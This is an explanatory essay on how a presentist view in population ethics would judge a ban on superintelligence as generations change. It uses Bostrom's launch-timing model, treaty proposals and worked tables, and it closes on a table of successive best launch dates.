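# How a superintelligence ban is judged by each new generation when only living people count

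## The ban, the people who count, and what time inconsistency means

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that would far outperform every human at nearly every kind of thinking. Several leading AI companies intend to build it within about a decade. Some researchers expect it to kill everyone if it comes too soon. Many people also hope it would cure diseases and greatly lengthen lives. Since 2025, campaigners, researchers and a few legislators have proposed banning it, sometimes with no end date.

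A ban that lasts for generations poses a particular problem for presentism, the view that only the welfare of people who exist at the time of a choice counts. This is a position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist, and is unrelated to the theory of the same name that only the present is real. Eighty years into a ban, almost everyone a presentist counted at the start is dead, and billions of people with different things to gain and lose have been born. A newborn will probably live to see a superintelligence that arrives in thirty years, while an eighty-year-old probably won't. So presentists might support the ban in year 0 and want it shortened, extended or scrapped in year 30, even though their principle and the facts have stayed the same.

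Philosophers have written almost nothing on that exact problem. The closest work is a model Nick Bostrom published in 2026 for choosing when to launch superintelligence. Other relevant ideas come from older work, much of it about whether to have children and about people who fail to stick to their plans.

### What a ban would forbid, and for how long

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, to go with their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft is only an illustration, and they admit they are not policymakers. States that joined would promise never to develop or deploy superintelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

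Nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so the two authors would instead limit the computation used in training to 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations per model. (DeepSeek-V3, a strong model in mid-2025, took about three times that.) For anything between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers would have to report the run in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor and stop it. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Owners of any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

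Many uses of AI stay legal under the ban. The agency's council could vote to exempt larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has a related draft agreement, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the permitted uses. So medicine keeps improving, but only as fast as humans and narrow AI tools can improve it. People still age and die, and they miss any benefits that only superintelligence could have provided.

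Whether safety research continues during the ban matters a lot. If researchers can't make progress, a launch in year 30 may be about as dangerous as a launch in year 0, and the people who waited will have gained little. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic and has written a long essay on restraining AI development, distinguishes an indefinite shutdown of nearly everything from restraint that leaves room for the safety work it is supposed to make time for. He favours a good deal of restraint, at least in an idealised form, but grants that delay has downsides for people alive today, which a presentist has to weigh against the falling risk.

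A permanent ban has no end date, so anyone who wants it to end has to undo it. The Yudkowsky–Soares treaty has this form, since its duration is "unlimited". Yudkowsky and Soares may not intend it to last forever. They write in their notes of preventing superintelligence "for as long as necessary", and the preamble refers to "present conditions". But people in year 30 who had come to favour a launch would find the treaty very hard to get out of. States could amend the main text only if no member objected. A country could withdraw on twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters as it left, and if it then tried to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sabotage or military strikes.

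A ban with a planned end stops on a set date or when some condition is met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a short public appeal from 2025 with more than 71,000 signatures, proposes roughly this kind of ban. It calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. These are minimum conditions, so a government could keep the ban even after both are met. The second condition matters here because it depends on the people alive at the time.

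A renewable ban lapses unless somebody votes to keep it. Neither the treaty nor the Statement works like this. Members of the treaty would hold a review conference every three years to check whether the treaty was achieving its purpose, but it would stay in force even if they never voted on anything.

One proposal can mix these forms. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in the US Congress that combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI, which would last until a new federal agency had rules in place. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would count a system as superintelligent if it merely matched human abilities across a broad range of tasks, a much lower threshold than Yudkowsky and Soares use. The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported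 in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Internationally, governments are a long way from a ban in late 2026. A September summit between presidents Trump and Xi ended with no binding agreement on AI, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. In November the head of the United Nations was still urging countries to set up safeguards within a year, as Euronews reported in *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

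A generation that disagrees with a permanent ban must organise to end it, while a renewable ban lapses unless a generation that agrees with it organises to keep it. Under either form, a presentist judging the ban on its merits faces the same choice at every date, to launch now or keep waiting. For simplicity, we can treat the launch as a single event that either succeeds or kills everyone. The chance that it kills everyone is the catastrophe probability, *p*, which may vary with the launch year.

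### Who counts

Presentism belongs to a family of "person-affecting" views, whose slogan is that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. The slogan is vague, and philosophers have read very different things into it. Gustaf Arrhenius (2003), in *The Person-Affecting Restriction, Comparativism, and the Moral Status of Potential People*, complained that writers on the subject mostly ran four positions together, and sorted them out in an endnote:

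- Presentists draw the line between people who exist now and people who don't.
- Necessitarians draw it between people who exist or will exist whatever we do and people whose existence depends on our choice.
- Actualists count everyone who has existed, exists or will exist in the actual world. They leave out people who could have existed but never do.
- Comparativists take outcomes two at a time. They give full weight to a person who exists in both. A person who exists in only one of the two (Arrhenius calls such people "uniquely realizable") gets less weight, or none on the strict version.

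The main rival outside the family is the total view. Greaves's survey, *Population axiology*, defines it as the view that one state of affairs is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. On this view, it makes no difference who has the well-being, when they live, or whether they would have existed anyway. Philosophers call such views impersonal.

The first three groups are nested. As Arrhenius points out, anyone who exists now also exists necessarily, since nothing we choose can make it the case that they never lived. Anyone who exists necessarily also exists actually. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person born fifty years from now may be actual without being necessary, or necessary without being present. So these views agree about everyone now alive, and nearly all the argument is about people who don't exist yet.

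Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* distinguishes symmetric person-affecting views, on which the welfare of the people left out doesn't matter at all, from asymmetric ones, on which their misery matters but their happiness doesn't. The distinction could matter if a long ban, or a launch, led to a future full of suffering, but it can be set aside as long as the future lives in question are good.

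Presentism is unpopular among philosophers, and the objections to it are serious. Greaves thinks it has few serious defenders, if any, and that people mostly slip into it in careless remarks, though Thornley reads one prominent moral philosopher, Frances Kamm, as largely presentist. But it is also the simplest way to make precise a common thought about AI timing, that the decision should depend on what happens to those of us alive now.

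### A child in year 10

Arrhenius illustrates the categories with a couple wondering whether to have a child. In our version, the couple lives under the ban, which starts in year 0. If the ban still holds in year 10, they have a daughter that year, Ada, who has a good life ahead of her.

Suppose first that the choice in year 0 is between launching at once and adopting the ban. If governments launch at once, Ada never exists. If the launch fails, it kills her parents. If it succeeds, it changes their lives so much that any child they have comes from a different egg and sperm, and so is a different person.

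The presentist leaves Ada out because she doesn't exist in year 0. The necessitarian leaves her out because she exists under only one of the two options, and the strict comparativist because she is uniquely realizable. The actualist can't say whether she counts without knowing what governments will actually do. If they adopt the ban, Ada will exist, so she already counts in year 0. If they launch, she is merely possible and doesn't count. On the total view she counts either way, and an immediate launch preventing her existence is a reason against it.

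In a different version of the choice, everyone in year 0 agrees that there will be a ban, and the only question is whether to launch in year 30 or year 80. If the first thirty years go the same way in both cases, Ada is born in both, so the necessitarian, the comparativist and the actualist all count her in full. The presentist still doesn't, because in year 0 she hasn't been born yet.

The last case is year 30, when Ada is twenty. Her contemporaries have to decide whether to launch that year or wait until year 80, and everyone counts her.

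| View | Year 0: launch now, or ban? | Year 0: launch in year 30, or in year 80? | Year 30: launch now, or in year 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Ada doesn't count | Ada doesn't count | Ada counts |
| Necessitarianism | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Actualism | Counts only if the ban in fact goes ahead | Counts | Counts |
| Strict comparativism | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Total view | Counts | Counts | Counts |

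The last two columns show the same decision at two dates. The options and their effects on Ada are the same at both dates. Only the presentist gives a different answer about her in year 30, and only because thirty years have passed.

A necessitarian's verdict can also change over time, when an option expires. Greaves describes a case with three options in which one person exists in two of the outcomes but not in the third. When the third option is available, that person is not necessary, so a necessitarian ignores her even when comparing the two outcomes that contain her. The same thing can happen to Ada. Suppose that in year 0 governments are choosing whether to launch now, in year 30 or in year 80. Ada doesn't exist if they launch now, so the necessitarian ignores her in the whole decision. By year 30 nobody can launch in year 0 any more, and she counts. The strict comparativist avoids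 this problem by comparing outcomes two at a time, but faces another. Arrhenius constructs three outcomes, with overlapping groups of people, which strict comparativists must rank in a circle: the second better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third.

People also leave the count. Many of those alive in year 0 have died by year 30, so the presentist no longer counts them. They still count on the other views, because the dead are both actual and necessary people. This difference hardly matters in practice because, posthumous harms aside, nothing anyone does in year 30 can make a finished life go better or worse.

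### Abandoning a plan without any news

A man decides on Sunday night to get up at six and go for a run, knowing that it will be dark, that he will have slept badly and that the bed will be warm. At six everything is as he expected, but he turns off the alarm and stays in bed.

He already knew all of those facts when he made the plan on Sunday night, and he thought it was the best plan. He has learned nothing since, but he no longer thinks so. Economists call this time inconsistency.

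An exact definition needs some care about what a plan is. Let a plan be a complete set of instructions, with something to do at each date for each thing that people might have found out by then. Suppose an evaluator in year 0 ranks plan *x* above all the others, and judges each of its instructions to be the best one for its situation. The evaluator's principle is time-inconsistent if, at some later date *t*:

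1. everyone has followed *x* so far;
2. what people have found out by *t* is something that *x* already had an instruction for;
3. the same principle, applied at *t*, ranks some other way of going on strictly above the one in *x*.

For presentism the principle can be written as a sum. Let *N<sub>t</sub>* be the set of people alive at date *t*, and let *w<sub>i</sub>(x)* be how well person *i*'s whole life goes under plan *x*. The presentist at *t* ranks plans by

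*V<sub>t</sub>(x)* = Σ E[*w<sub>i</sub>(x)*], summed over everyone in *N<sub>t</sub>*,

where E stands for the expected value, given what people know at *t*. Adding up welfare is one choice among several, and Greaves makes the same assumption for definiteness when testing these theories. Taking expected values is another choice. A launch is a gamble, and Thornley notes that it remains an open question how person-affecting views should deal with risk, so this is the simplest extension and not the only one.

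With no surprises, only the set of people counted in the formula changes. The sum leaves out Ada in year 0 but includes her in year 30, along with everyone else born since the ban began. The ban therefore differs from the example of the man and his alarm, where one person's preference flips, because under the ban nobody's preference needs to change. A grandmother in year 0 and her granddaughter in year 30 can correctly apply the same principle to the same forecast and reach opposite recommendations. This fits the definition of time inconsistency because the definition is about the principle, and both of them are using the same one, though some will say that this is an ordinary disagreement between two people and that "inconsistency" is too harsh a word for it.

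A change of mind based on new evidence is easy to mistake for time inconsistency. Suppose the year-0 plan is to launch in year 30, but in year 28 researchers discover that their best safety method doesn't work, so the people of year 30 postpone the launch. This is consistent with the original plan as long as the people of year 0 would have chosen the same delay if they had known about the discovery. The first condition in the Statement on Superintelligence also makes the decision depend on new evidence, because it keeps the ban in place until scientists agree about safety.

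The other is a plan that never settled the question. If the man had set his alarm only to see how he felt at six, he could stay in bed without breaking his plan. Similarly, if the plan in year 0 is just to hold a review in year 30, nobody breaks it by extending the ban or by ending it. But a review clause can hide an inconsistency. The people of year 0 can say what they would want the reviewers to decide for each way the evidence might turn out. If they can foresee that the reviewers will decide differently on the same evidence, because the reviewers will be counting different people, then the conflict already exists, even though it won't come up until the review.

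In reality, a lot of new evidence would arrive over eighty years, so nobody is ever likely to see a ban extended only because the population had changed. If a ban were extended in year 30, new evidence and the new population would probably both have contributed, and historians might never agree on how much. The only way to isolate the effect of the new population is to assume that no new evidence arrives.

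Suppose that everyone, at every date, shares the same forecast, and that it proves correct. It covers whether and how much *p* falls as the launch is delayed, how many people die and are born each year, and what a successful launch would do for someone of a given age. Suppose also that the best option for the people alive in year 0, among launching then, launching in some later year and never launching, involves waiting. Is that option still the best one available for the people alive in year 30, or for those alive in year 80?

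## How the people alive at one date would judge a ban

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out which launch date would be best for everyone alive now. He leaves out people who might live in the far future, though much of his earlier work gave them enormous weight. He compares a launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so a ban doesn't keep the people living under it safe either.

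For most of the paper, the measure is how many more years the average living person can expect to live. This is a simple case of the presentist sum *V<sub>t</sub>*, with years of life standing in for welfare.

### Launch now or never

Suppose the only options are to launch today or to adopt a ban that nobody ever lifts. Bostrom assumes that without superintelligence the average person would live another 40 years, which is roughly life expectancy at birth worldwide (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If a launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

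Launching therefore beats the permanent ban when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any catastrophe probability below about 97%. A 3% chance of success is enough, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

This 97% is the break-even risk, and it depends heavily on how much life a successful launch would add. If people gained only 20 years, perhaps because nobody worked out how to stop ageing, they would be comparing 60 years with 40, and the break-even risk would fall to 33%. An average gain of 20 years could also mean that one person in 68 gets the full 1,400 years while everyone else gains nothing, so the 33% figure also covers a case where only the rich get the new medicine. If life after a launch were also twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise to 67% with the 20-year gain and 98.6% with the full gain.

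### Waiting for the risk to fall

In practice people could also launch later, after safety researchers have had time to reduce the risk. Bostrom models this with four quantities:

- *m*<sub>0</sub> = 1/40, the yearly death rate before a launch
- *m*<sub>1</sub> = 1/1,400, the yearly death rate after a successful one
- *p*<sub>0</sub>, the chance that a launch today would kill everyone
- *r*, the rate at which safety work shrinks that chance, so that a launch in year *t* has catastrophe probability *p*(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

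A person alive today can then expect this many more years if the launch comes in year *t*:

*L*(*t*) = (1 − e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup> × (1 − *p*(*t*))/*m*<sub>1</sub>

A person's expected remaining years of life have two parts. The first is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the 1,400 years they get if the launch succeeds, multiplied by the chance that they are still alive for it and the chance that it succeeds.

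The best date comes from setting the derivative of *L* to zero, but we can get the same answer by asking whether it's worth waiting a little longer when the risk stands at *p*. Per year of waiting, each person runs a chance *m*<sub>0</sub> of dying and so missing a launch worth (1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> years to them. In return the risk falls by *rp*, which is worth *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> years, and they also get to live the year itself. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the benefit:

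*m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*)/*m*<sub>1</sub> = *rp*/*m*<sub>1</sub> + 1

Multiplying through by *m*<sub>1</sub> and solving for *p* gives the risk threshold:

*p*\* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

If today's risk is at or below *p*\*, the best time to launch is now. Otherwise people should wait until the risk has fallen to *p*\*, which takes

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln(*p*<sub>0</sub>/*p*\*) years.

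With no safety progress, *r* is zero and the threshold becomes 1 − *m*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub>, or 97%. This is the break-even risk again, because waiting achieves nothing if the risk never falls.

If a launch today would be 80% likely to kill everyone and the risk falls by 10% a year (from 80% to 72%, then to about 65%, and so on), then *r* = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The threshold is 0.0243/0.1304, a little under 19%, and the risk takes 13.8 years to fall to that level.

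At the start, a year's delay loses the average person about 7 expected life-years and gains them well over 100. By year 14, the loss from another year's delay has risen to about 28 life-years, because a launch has become much more likely to succeed and people who die before it miss out on more. The gain has fallen to about the same amount.

Here is what other dates would give the people alive in year 0. The figures are our own arithmetic from Bostrom's formula.

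| Launch date | Risk at launch | Expected further years of life |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 80% | 280 |
| Year 13.8 | 18.6% | 818 |
| Year 30 | 3.4% | 660 |
| Year 80 | 0.02% | 224 |
| Never | none | 40 |

Waiting 80 years is worse for these people than launching immediately at 80% risk. The launch is almost perfectly safe by then, but about 86% of them have already died. Even with the best launch date, after 13.8 years, 29% of them die before the launch and the survivors face nearly a one-in-five chance of dying in it.

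The wait is longest when safety progresses at a moderate pace, or when the starting risk of doom is close to 100%. If the risk fell by 90% a year, people would need to wait only 1.9 years. If it fell by 0.1% a year, they would do best to launch at once, because too many of them would die before the delay made much difference.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far we have assumed that a year of life counts the same whenever it comes, and that 1,400 years are exactly 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one at a time, keeping each change as he adds the next. The waiting times below are his, and we calculated the break-even risks and the first three risks at launch from his formulas.

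| Version | Break-even risk, launch now or never | Best wait in the 80% case | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 13.8 years | 18.6% |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 44% | 15.8 years | 15.1% |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% | 11.1 years | 24.7% |
| People are also risk-averse | 61% | 12.5 years | 21.4% |

Discounting makes people more cautious here because most of what they gain lies centuries away. At 3% a year, 1,400 years count as about 33 and 40 years as about 18, so a successful launch is less than twice as good as an ordinary life. But if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, because an impatient person also wants the better life to start soon. When life after launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 12.2 years to 10.1.

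A better life after launch justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. If life became ten times as good, the best wait would be 8.6 years, and by our arithmetic it would never fall below about 8 years, however good life became. When the gain is large enough, the best choice depends on people's chance of living to enjoy it, and in this case they improve that chance by waiting out the most dangerous years.

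Risk aversion makes the date later. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, though someone who cared only about expected years would be indifferent. Bostrom models this reluctance with a standard formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before, and he bases the degree of risk aversion on studies of how people value length of life. Under that formula, leaving discounting aside, 1,400 years of life are about 14 times as good as 40, although they are 35 times as long.

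None of these changes moves the best launch date by more than a few years, but they matter much more to the choice between launching now and never launching. At 80% risk, an immediate launch is better than a permanent ban in the basic model but worse in the other three versions.

### Stopping before or after the system exists

The timing model assumes that safety researchers make progress at a steady pace, but Bostrom expects moderate progress until developers have a system ready to launch, then a burst while researchers test and modify the actual system, and then a slowdown as they run out of easy improvements. In one set of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

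If this is roughly right, existing people would want to reach that point quickly and pause there. Suppose a launch today would carry an 80% risk, developers would normally need twenty years to build the system, and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. If people could control the pace of development, it would be best for them to launch in about seven years, including a pause just before launch.

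A ban on building superintelligence stops development before the system exists, when, on these assumptions, a year of delay reduces the risk much less than it would just afterwards. For a presentist, this counts against most of the proposed bans. But nobody has measured the assumed rates of progress, and pausing later depends on being able to stop with a dangerous system already built, which supporters of a ban would probably say they don't trust anyone to do.

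Bostrom also considers people who don't know how risky a launch would be but can test the system as they go. Their best plan is a rule for responding to the test results. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch date from 3.9 years to about 5, and in another it brings the date forward from 6.3 years to 4.2.

### What this means for a permanent ban

In the basic model, a permanent ban is the best option only if the risk never falls below 97%. If it ever did, the people still alive would gain by launching. The treaty drafted by Yudkowsky and Soares has no end date, and they think that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. But even if the risk starts at 99%, a permanent ban is best in this model only if there is no progress at all in reducing it. The best wait would be 15.9 years if the risk fell by 10% a year, 35.5 years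 if it fell by 1% a year, and 58.1 years if it fell by 0.1% a year.

The other way to justify a permanent ban is to argue that superintelligence would add little to people's lives. If it added only 20 years, the ban would be best as long as the risk stayed above 33%, a level many people who worry about AI would find believable. Even then, a launch eventually becomes worthwhile if the risk keeps falling. By our arithmetic, if the risk starts at 80% and falls by 10% a year, it is best to wait about 24 years, until the risk reaches a threshold of about 6%. If superintelligence added nothing at all, no level of risk would be worth taking.

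Heavy discounting has much the same effect as a small gain from launch, since it makes most of the extra centuries count for almost nothing. Suppose the risk starts at 80% and falls by only 1% a year. The best wait is then 14.3 years without discounting and 75.8 years at a 3% discount rate. Making life after launch twice as good cuts the longer wait to 27.1 years. So a presentist can support a very long ban, but only if they think that the starting risk is high, that progress in reducing it is slow, and that the benefits of a launch would be fairly modest.

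A presentist who thinks the ban should last 14 years may still have to vote on one with no end date. The choice then depends on whether anyone will lift it. If nobody ever could, the basic model would favour launching today at 80% risk over signing the treaty, because launching gives 280 expected years of life and the ban gives 40. If the next generation could easily repeal the ban, signing would be much better than launching today. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

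### Objections to the calculation

Readers argued at length about the paper when Bostrom posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Some of their criticisms are objections to presentism itself, but others would matter even to a committed presentist.

In a footnote to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom allows *p* to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter applied this to a deal that would give 3% of people another 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. The average is 42 years, so the deal is worthwhile under the launch-or-never model. The commenter thought most people would find it reprehensible, and argued that the original gamble, a 97% chance of killing everyone, is even worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave no survivors to have children.

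Bostrom replied that he meant to show only that taking a 97% risk would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that the deal would let some people live far longer than others.

These are reasonable replies, but they rely on something besides adding up expected welfare. If a lottery picks the survivors, each person has the same 3% chance of a long life in both cases, so the presentist sum is the same. Risk aversion about one's own life doesn't distinguish the cases either, because each person faces the same risk in both. Presentists who reject the lottery but accept the gamble need a further principle, such as a rule against killing or a concern for equality.

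In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström, a harsher critic, calls it abhorrent to argue for speeding up AI in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and can disown his conclusions by saying he was merely exploring one perspective. He also complains that Bostrom's paper substitutes people's well-being for what they want. He thinks ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 as crazy, even if accepting it gave them the chance to live to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, whereas Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence.

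In the forum discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, worth examining separately. He also pointed out that a surgeon can explain the odds to a patient without taking the decision away from them. This seems a fair answer to the question of consent, since calculating what would benefit people doesn't determine who gets to decide.

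The complaint about what people want is harder for a presentist to dismiss. Presentism is a view about whose welfare counts, and it leaves open what welfare consists of. Many people alive now want their children to have good lives and humanity to continue, and on some theories of welfare their own lives go worse if those wishes fail. Bostrom thinks care for relatives may roughly cancel out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake while the grandchildren would hurry for their grandparents' sake. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a wish for humanity to survive, which favours only caution.

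Even a weak wish of this kind can lengthen the wait by years. Another commenter rebuilt Bostrom's basic model and supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20%, falling by 10% a year, the wait grew from 8 months to 11 years. In our 80% case, the same sacrifice extends it from about 14 years to 24. Launching a few years before or after the best date makes little difference to existing people, so a small concern for anything else can determine when to launch.

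Several commenters disputed the assumption that only superintelligence can bring very long lives. Biologists might learn to slow ageing without it, or AI systems well short of superintelligence might help them. One commenter complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of slowing ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom does say that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify much longer delays. In the discussion he agreed that faster progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait, but noted that progress so far has been slow.

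This matters especially for a long ban that leaves medical research alone, as the proposals described earlier mostly would. If ordinary medicine doubled the average person's remaining life from 40 years to 80, then by our arithmetic the threshold in the 80% case would fall from 19% to 10%, and the wait would grow from 14 years to 20. That change is noticeable, but it wouldn't justify a permanent ban.

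Assuming a life much longer than 1,400 years would barely change the result in the 80% case, even in the basic model, because 1,400 years is already far longer than the alternative of 40. As *m*<sub>1</sub> shrinks towards zero, the threshold rises only from 18.6% to 19.2% and the wait falls from 13.8 years to 13.6. Some readers also found the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and one suggested that a million or a billion years would have made launching immediately the answer in all but extreme cases, but in the 80% case the answer would still be to wait.

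A more serious problem is that the model treats death as the worst outcome of a failed launch. One commenter worried that a few powerful people might control the AI while everyone else lives in permanent servitude. If that is a real possibility, existing people should accept less risk than these thresholds suggest. Bostrom also points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, which would be a reason to accept more risk.

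Finally, a commenter argued that if earlier generations had used the same calculation, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The model does favor such gambles. Suppose the risk is 80% and falls by only 0.1% a year. In a thousand years it would be down to 29%, but existing people do best to launch at once, because none of them expects to live that long. An earlier timing model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), gives a similar result. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

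### Running the model again later

One of Bostrom's readers thought that repeating the calculation in later years, to see how the verdict changes, would reveal a serious problem. If the model favours a three-year delay today, and everyone alive next year also has 40 years left, it would seem to favour another three-year delay then, and so on forever.

The best launch date stays the same as the years pass, because the risk keeps falling. If the risk starts at 80%, the best date as judged in year 0 is year 13.8. By year 5 the risk has fallen to 47%, and the formula gives a further wait of 8.8 years, so the people alive then would still endorse a launch in year 13.8.

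They do so because the death rate is constant, even though some of the original population has died and many children have been born. A newborn, an eighty-year-old and someone who has already lived through thirty years of the ban all have a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, and all can expect another 40 years. If Ada is born in year 10, she has the same prospects as her parents, and her best launch date is the same as theirs.

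Adding another person to the presentist sum makes the total larger but doesn't change which date is best, because the threshold depends only on *m*<sub>0</sub>, *m*<sub>1</sub> and *r*. Discounting at a constant rate or making life better after the launch doesn't change this either, because both also affect everyone equally.

The version with risk aversion is a small exception. Bostrom's formula counts years from the day of the calculation, so repeating it partway through the wait gives a slightly different answer. Starting at 80% risk, the best wait is 12.5 years. The risk reaches 50% after about four and a half years, and recalculating then gives a further wait of 8.4 years, which puts the launch a few months later than planned. This inconsistency would occur even if nobody had been born or died in the meantime.

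A person's risk of dying depends on their age and health. Bostrom acknowledges this when he says the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, but his formulas treat everyone as having the same 40 years left. To find out whether a new generation would change the date, we have to replace the constant death rate with one that depends on age.

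## How the verdict changes as the old die and the young are born

Once the death rate depends on age, the old and the ill should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they may not live to see a later one. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly should also want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and more to gain. He describes this as a conflict between demographic groups, though people's stated preferences may not divide this way, partly because they disagree about how dangerous the launch would be.

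During a long ban everyone moves from the patient end of this range to the impatient end. People who were 30 in year 0 are 60 in year 30. Meanwhile, new people arrive at the patient end. So it helps to follow two groups:

- The closed cohort is everyone alive in year 0, followed forward without adding anyone born later. It gets older every year until nobody is left.
- The refreshed population is everyone alive at some later date, including those born since the ban began. If births keep pace with deaths, it stays about as young as the population of year 0.

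A presentist in year 0 wants the date for superintelligence that is best for the people alive then. By year 30, some of those people have died and others have been born, so a presentist wants the date that is best for this changed population.

### An example with eighty-year lives

We built the following example on Bostrom's formula. Suppose everyone dies on their 80th birthday unless a launch succeeds first. Ages are evenly spread from 0 to 80, so one person in 80 dies each year, and the same number are born. A launch in year 0 would be 80% likely to kill everyone, and safety work cuts that risk by 1% a year (*r* = −ln(0.99), or about 0.01). As before, a successful launch replaces the remaining years of everyone still alive with another 1,400 years on average.

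If people thought only of themselves, each would want the launch just before their own 80th birthday. Until then, waiting makes the launch safer, and they are certain to survive the wait. A 60-year-old would choose year 20 and a newborn year 80. The presentist adds up everyone's prospects and looks for the best compromise.

After *T* years, the survivors of the closed cohort are all between *T* and 80 years old. Equal numbers of them turn 80 each year, so their death rate is

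*h*(*T*) = 1/(80 − *T*).

This starts at 1 in 80 and rises to 1 in 55 by year 25 and 1 in 20 by year 60. We can find the cohort's risk threshold in the same way as in the constant-death-rate model, by asking when another year's wait stops being worthwhile. The only change is that *h* replaces *m*<sub>0</sub>:

*p*\* = (*h* − 1/1,400)/(*h* + *r*)

The threshold rises with *h*. Fewer of the survivors will live to see a safer launch, so they should accept a more dangerous one. The refreshed population's threshold does not rise with *h*, because 1 in 80 of its members die every year.

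| Year | Risk of a launch that year | Share of the closed cohort still alive | Closed cohort's threshold | Refreshed population's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| 25 | 62% | 69% | 62% | 52% |
| 42 | 52% | 48% | 70% | 52% |
| 60 | 44% | 25% | 82% | 52% |

The risk falls to the closed cohort's threshold shortly after year 25, when both are about 62%. That is the best time to launch for the people alive in year 0. Launching then gives them an average of 385 more years of life, compared with 280 if governments launch immediately and 40 if they never launch.

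With a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, the best wait for the same risk and rate of progress was only 14.3 years. The average person has 40 years left in both models, but twice as many people die in the first year under the constant death rate, so waiting does more harm from the start.

### What happens in year 25

Suppose the launch date arrives and everything has gone as forecast. Ada, born in year 10, is now 15. About 31% of the people alive were born under the ban, and none of them counted when the presentist of year 0 chose the date.

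As a group, the survivors from year 0 still want to launch. They have become more willing to take risks as they have aged, but the original plan already allowed for this. Ageing and death change which risks are acceptable, but the later verdict contradicts the earlier one only because people were born during the ban. Without those births, a presentist would endorse the same launch date every year.

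For the survivors, waiting one more year gains and loses the same amount, about 9.7 expected life-years. The refreshed population gains just as much but loses only 6.6, because a smaller share of them will die in the coming year. So the presentist of year 25 recommends waiting. If we restart the calculation with evenly spread ages and a risk of 62%, the best launch date is another 10 years away, in year 36, when the risk is 56%.

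On average, the people alive in year 25 gain only about 16 expected years from this postponement, or 3% of what they could expect from launching at once. This average combines large gains for the young with losses for the old. Those born under the ban gain 96 years each, since all of them will still be alive in year 36 and the launch will be safer. The survivors from year 0 lose 22 years on average. A 75-year-old loses nearly all of their expected remaining years, because the postponement replaces a 38% chance of another 1,400 years with certain death at 80.

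In year 36 the same thing happens again, though the population has less to gain from waiting because the risk is lower.

| Population alive in | Best launch date for them | Risk at that date |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 25.3 | 62.0% |
| Year 25.3 | Year 35.7 | 55.9% |
| Year 35.7 | Year 39.8 | 53.6% |
| Year 39.8 | Year 41.4 | 52.8% |
| Year 41.4 | Year 42.0 | 52.5% |

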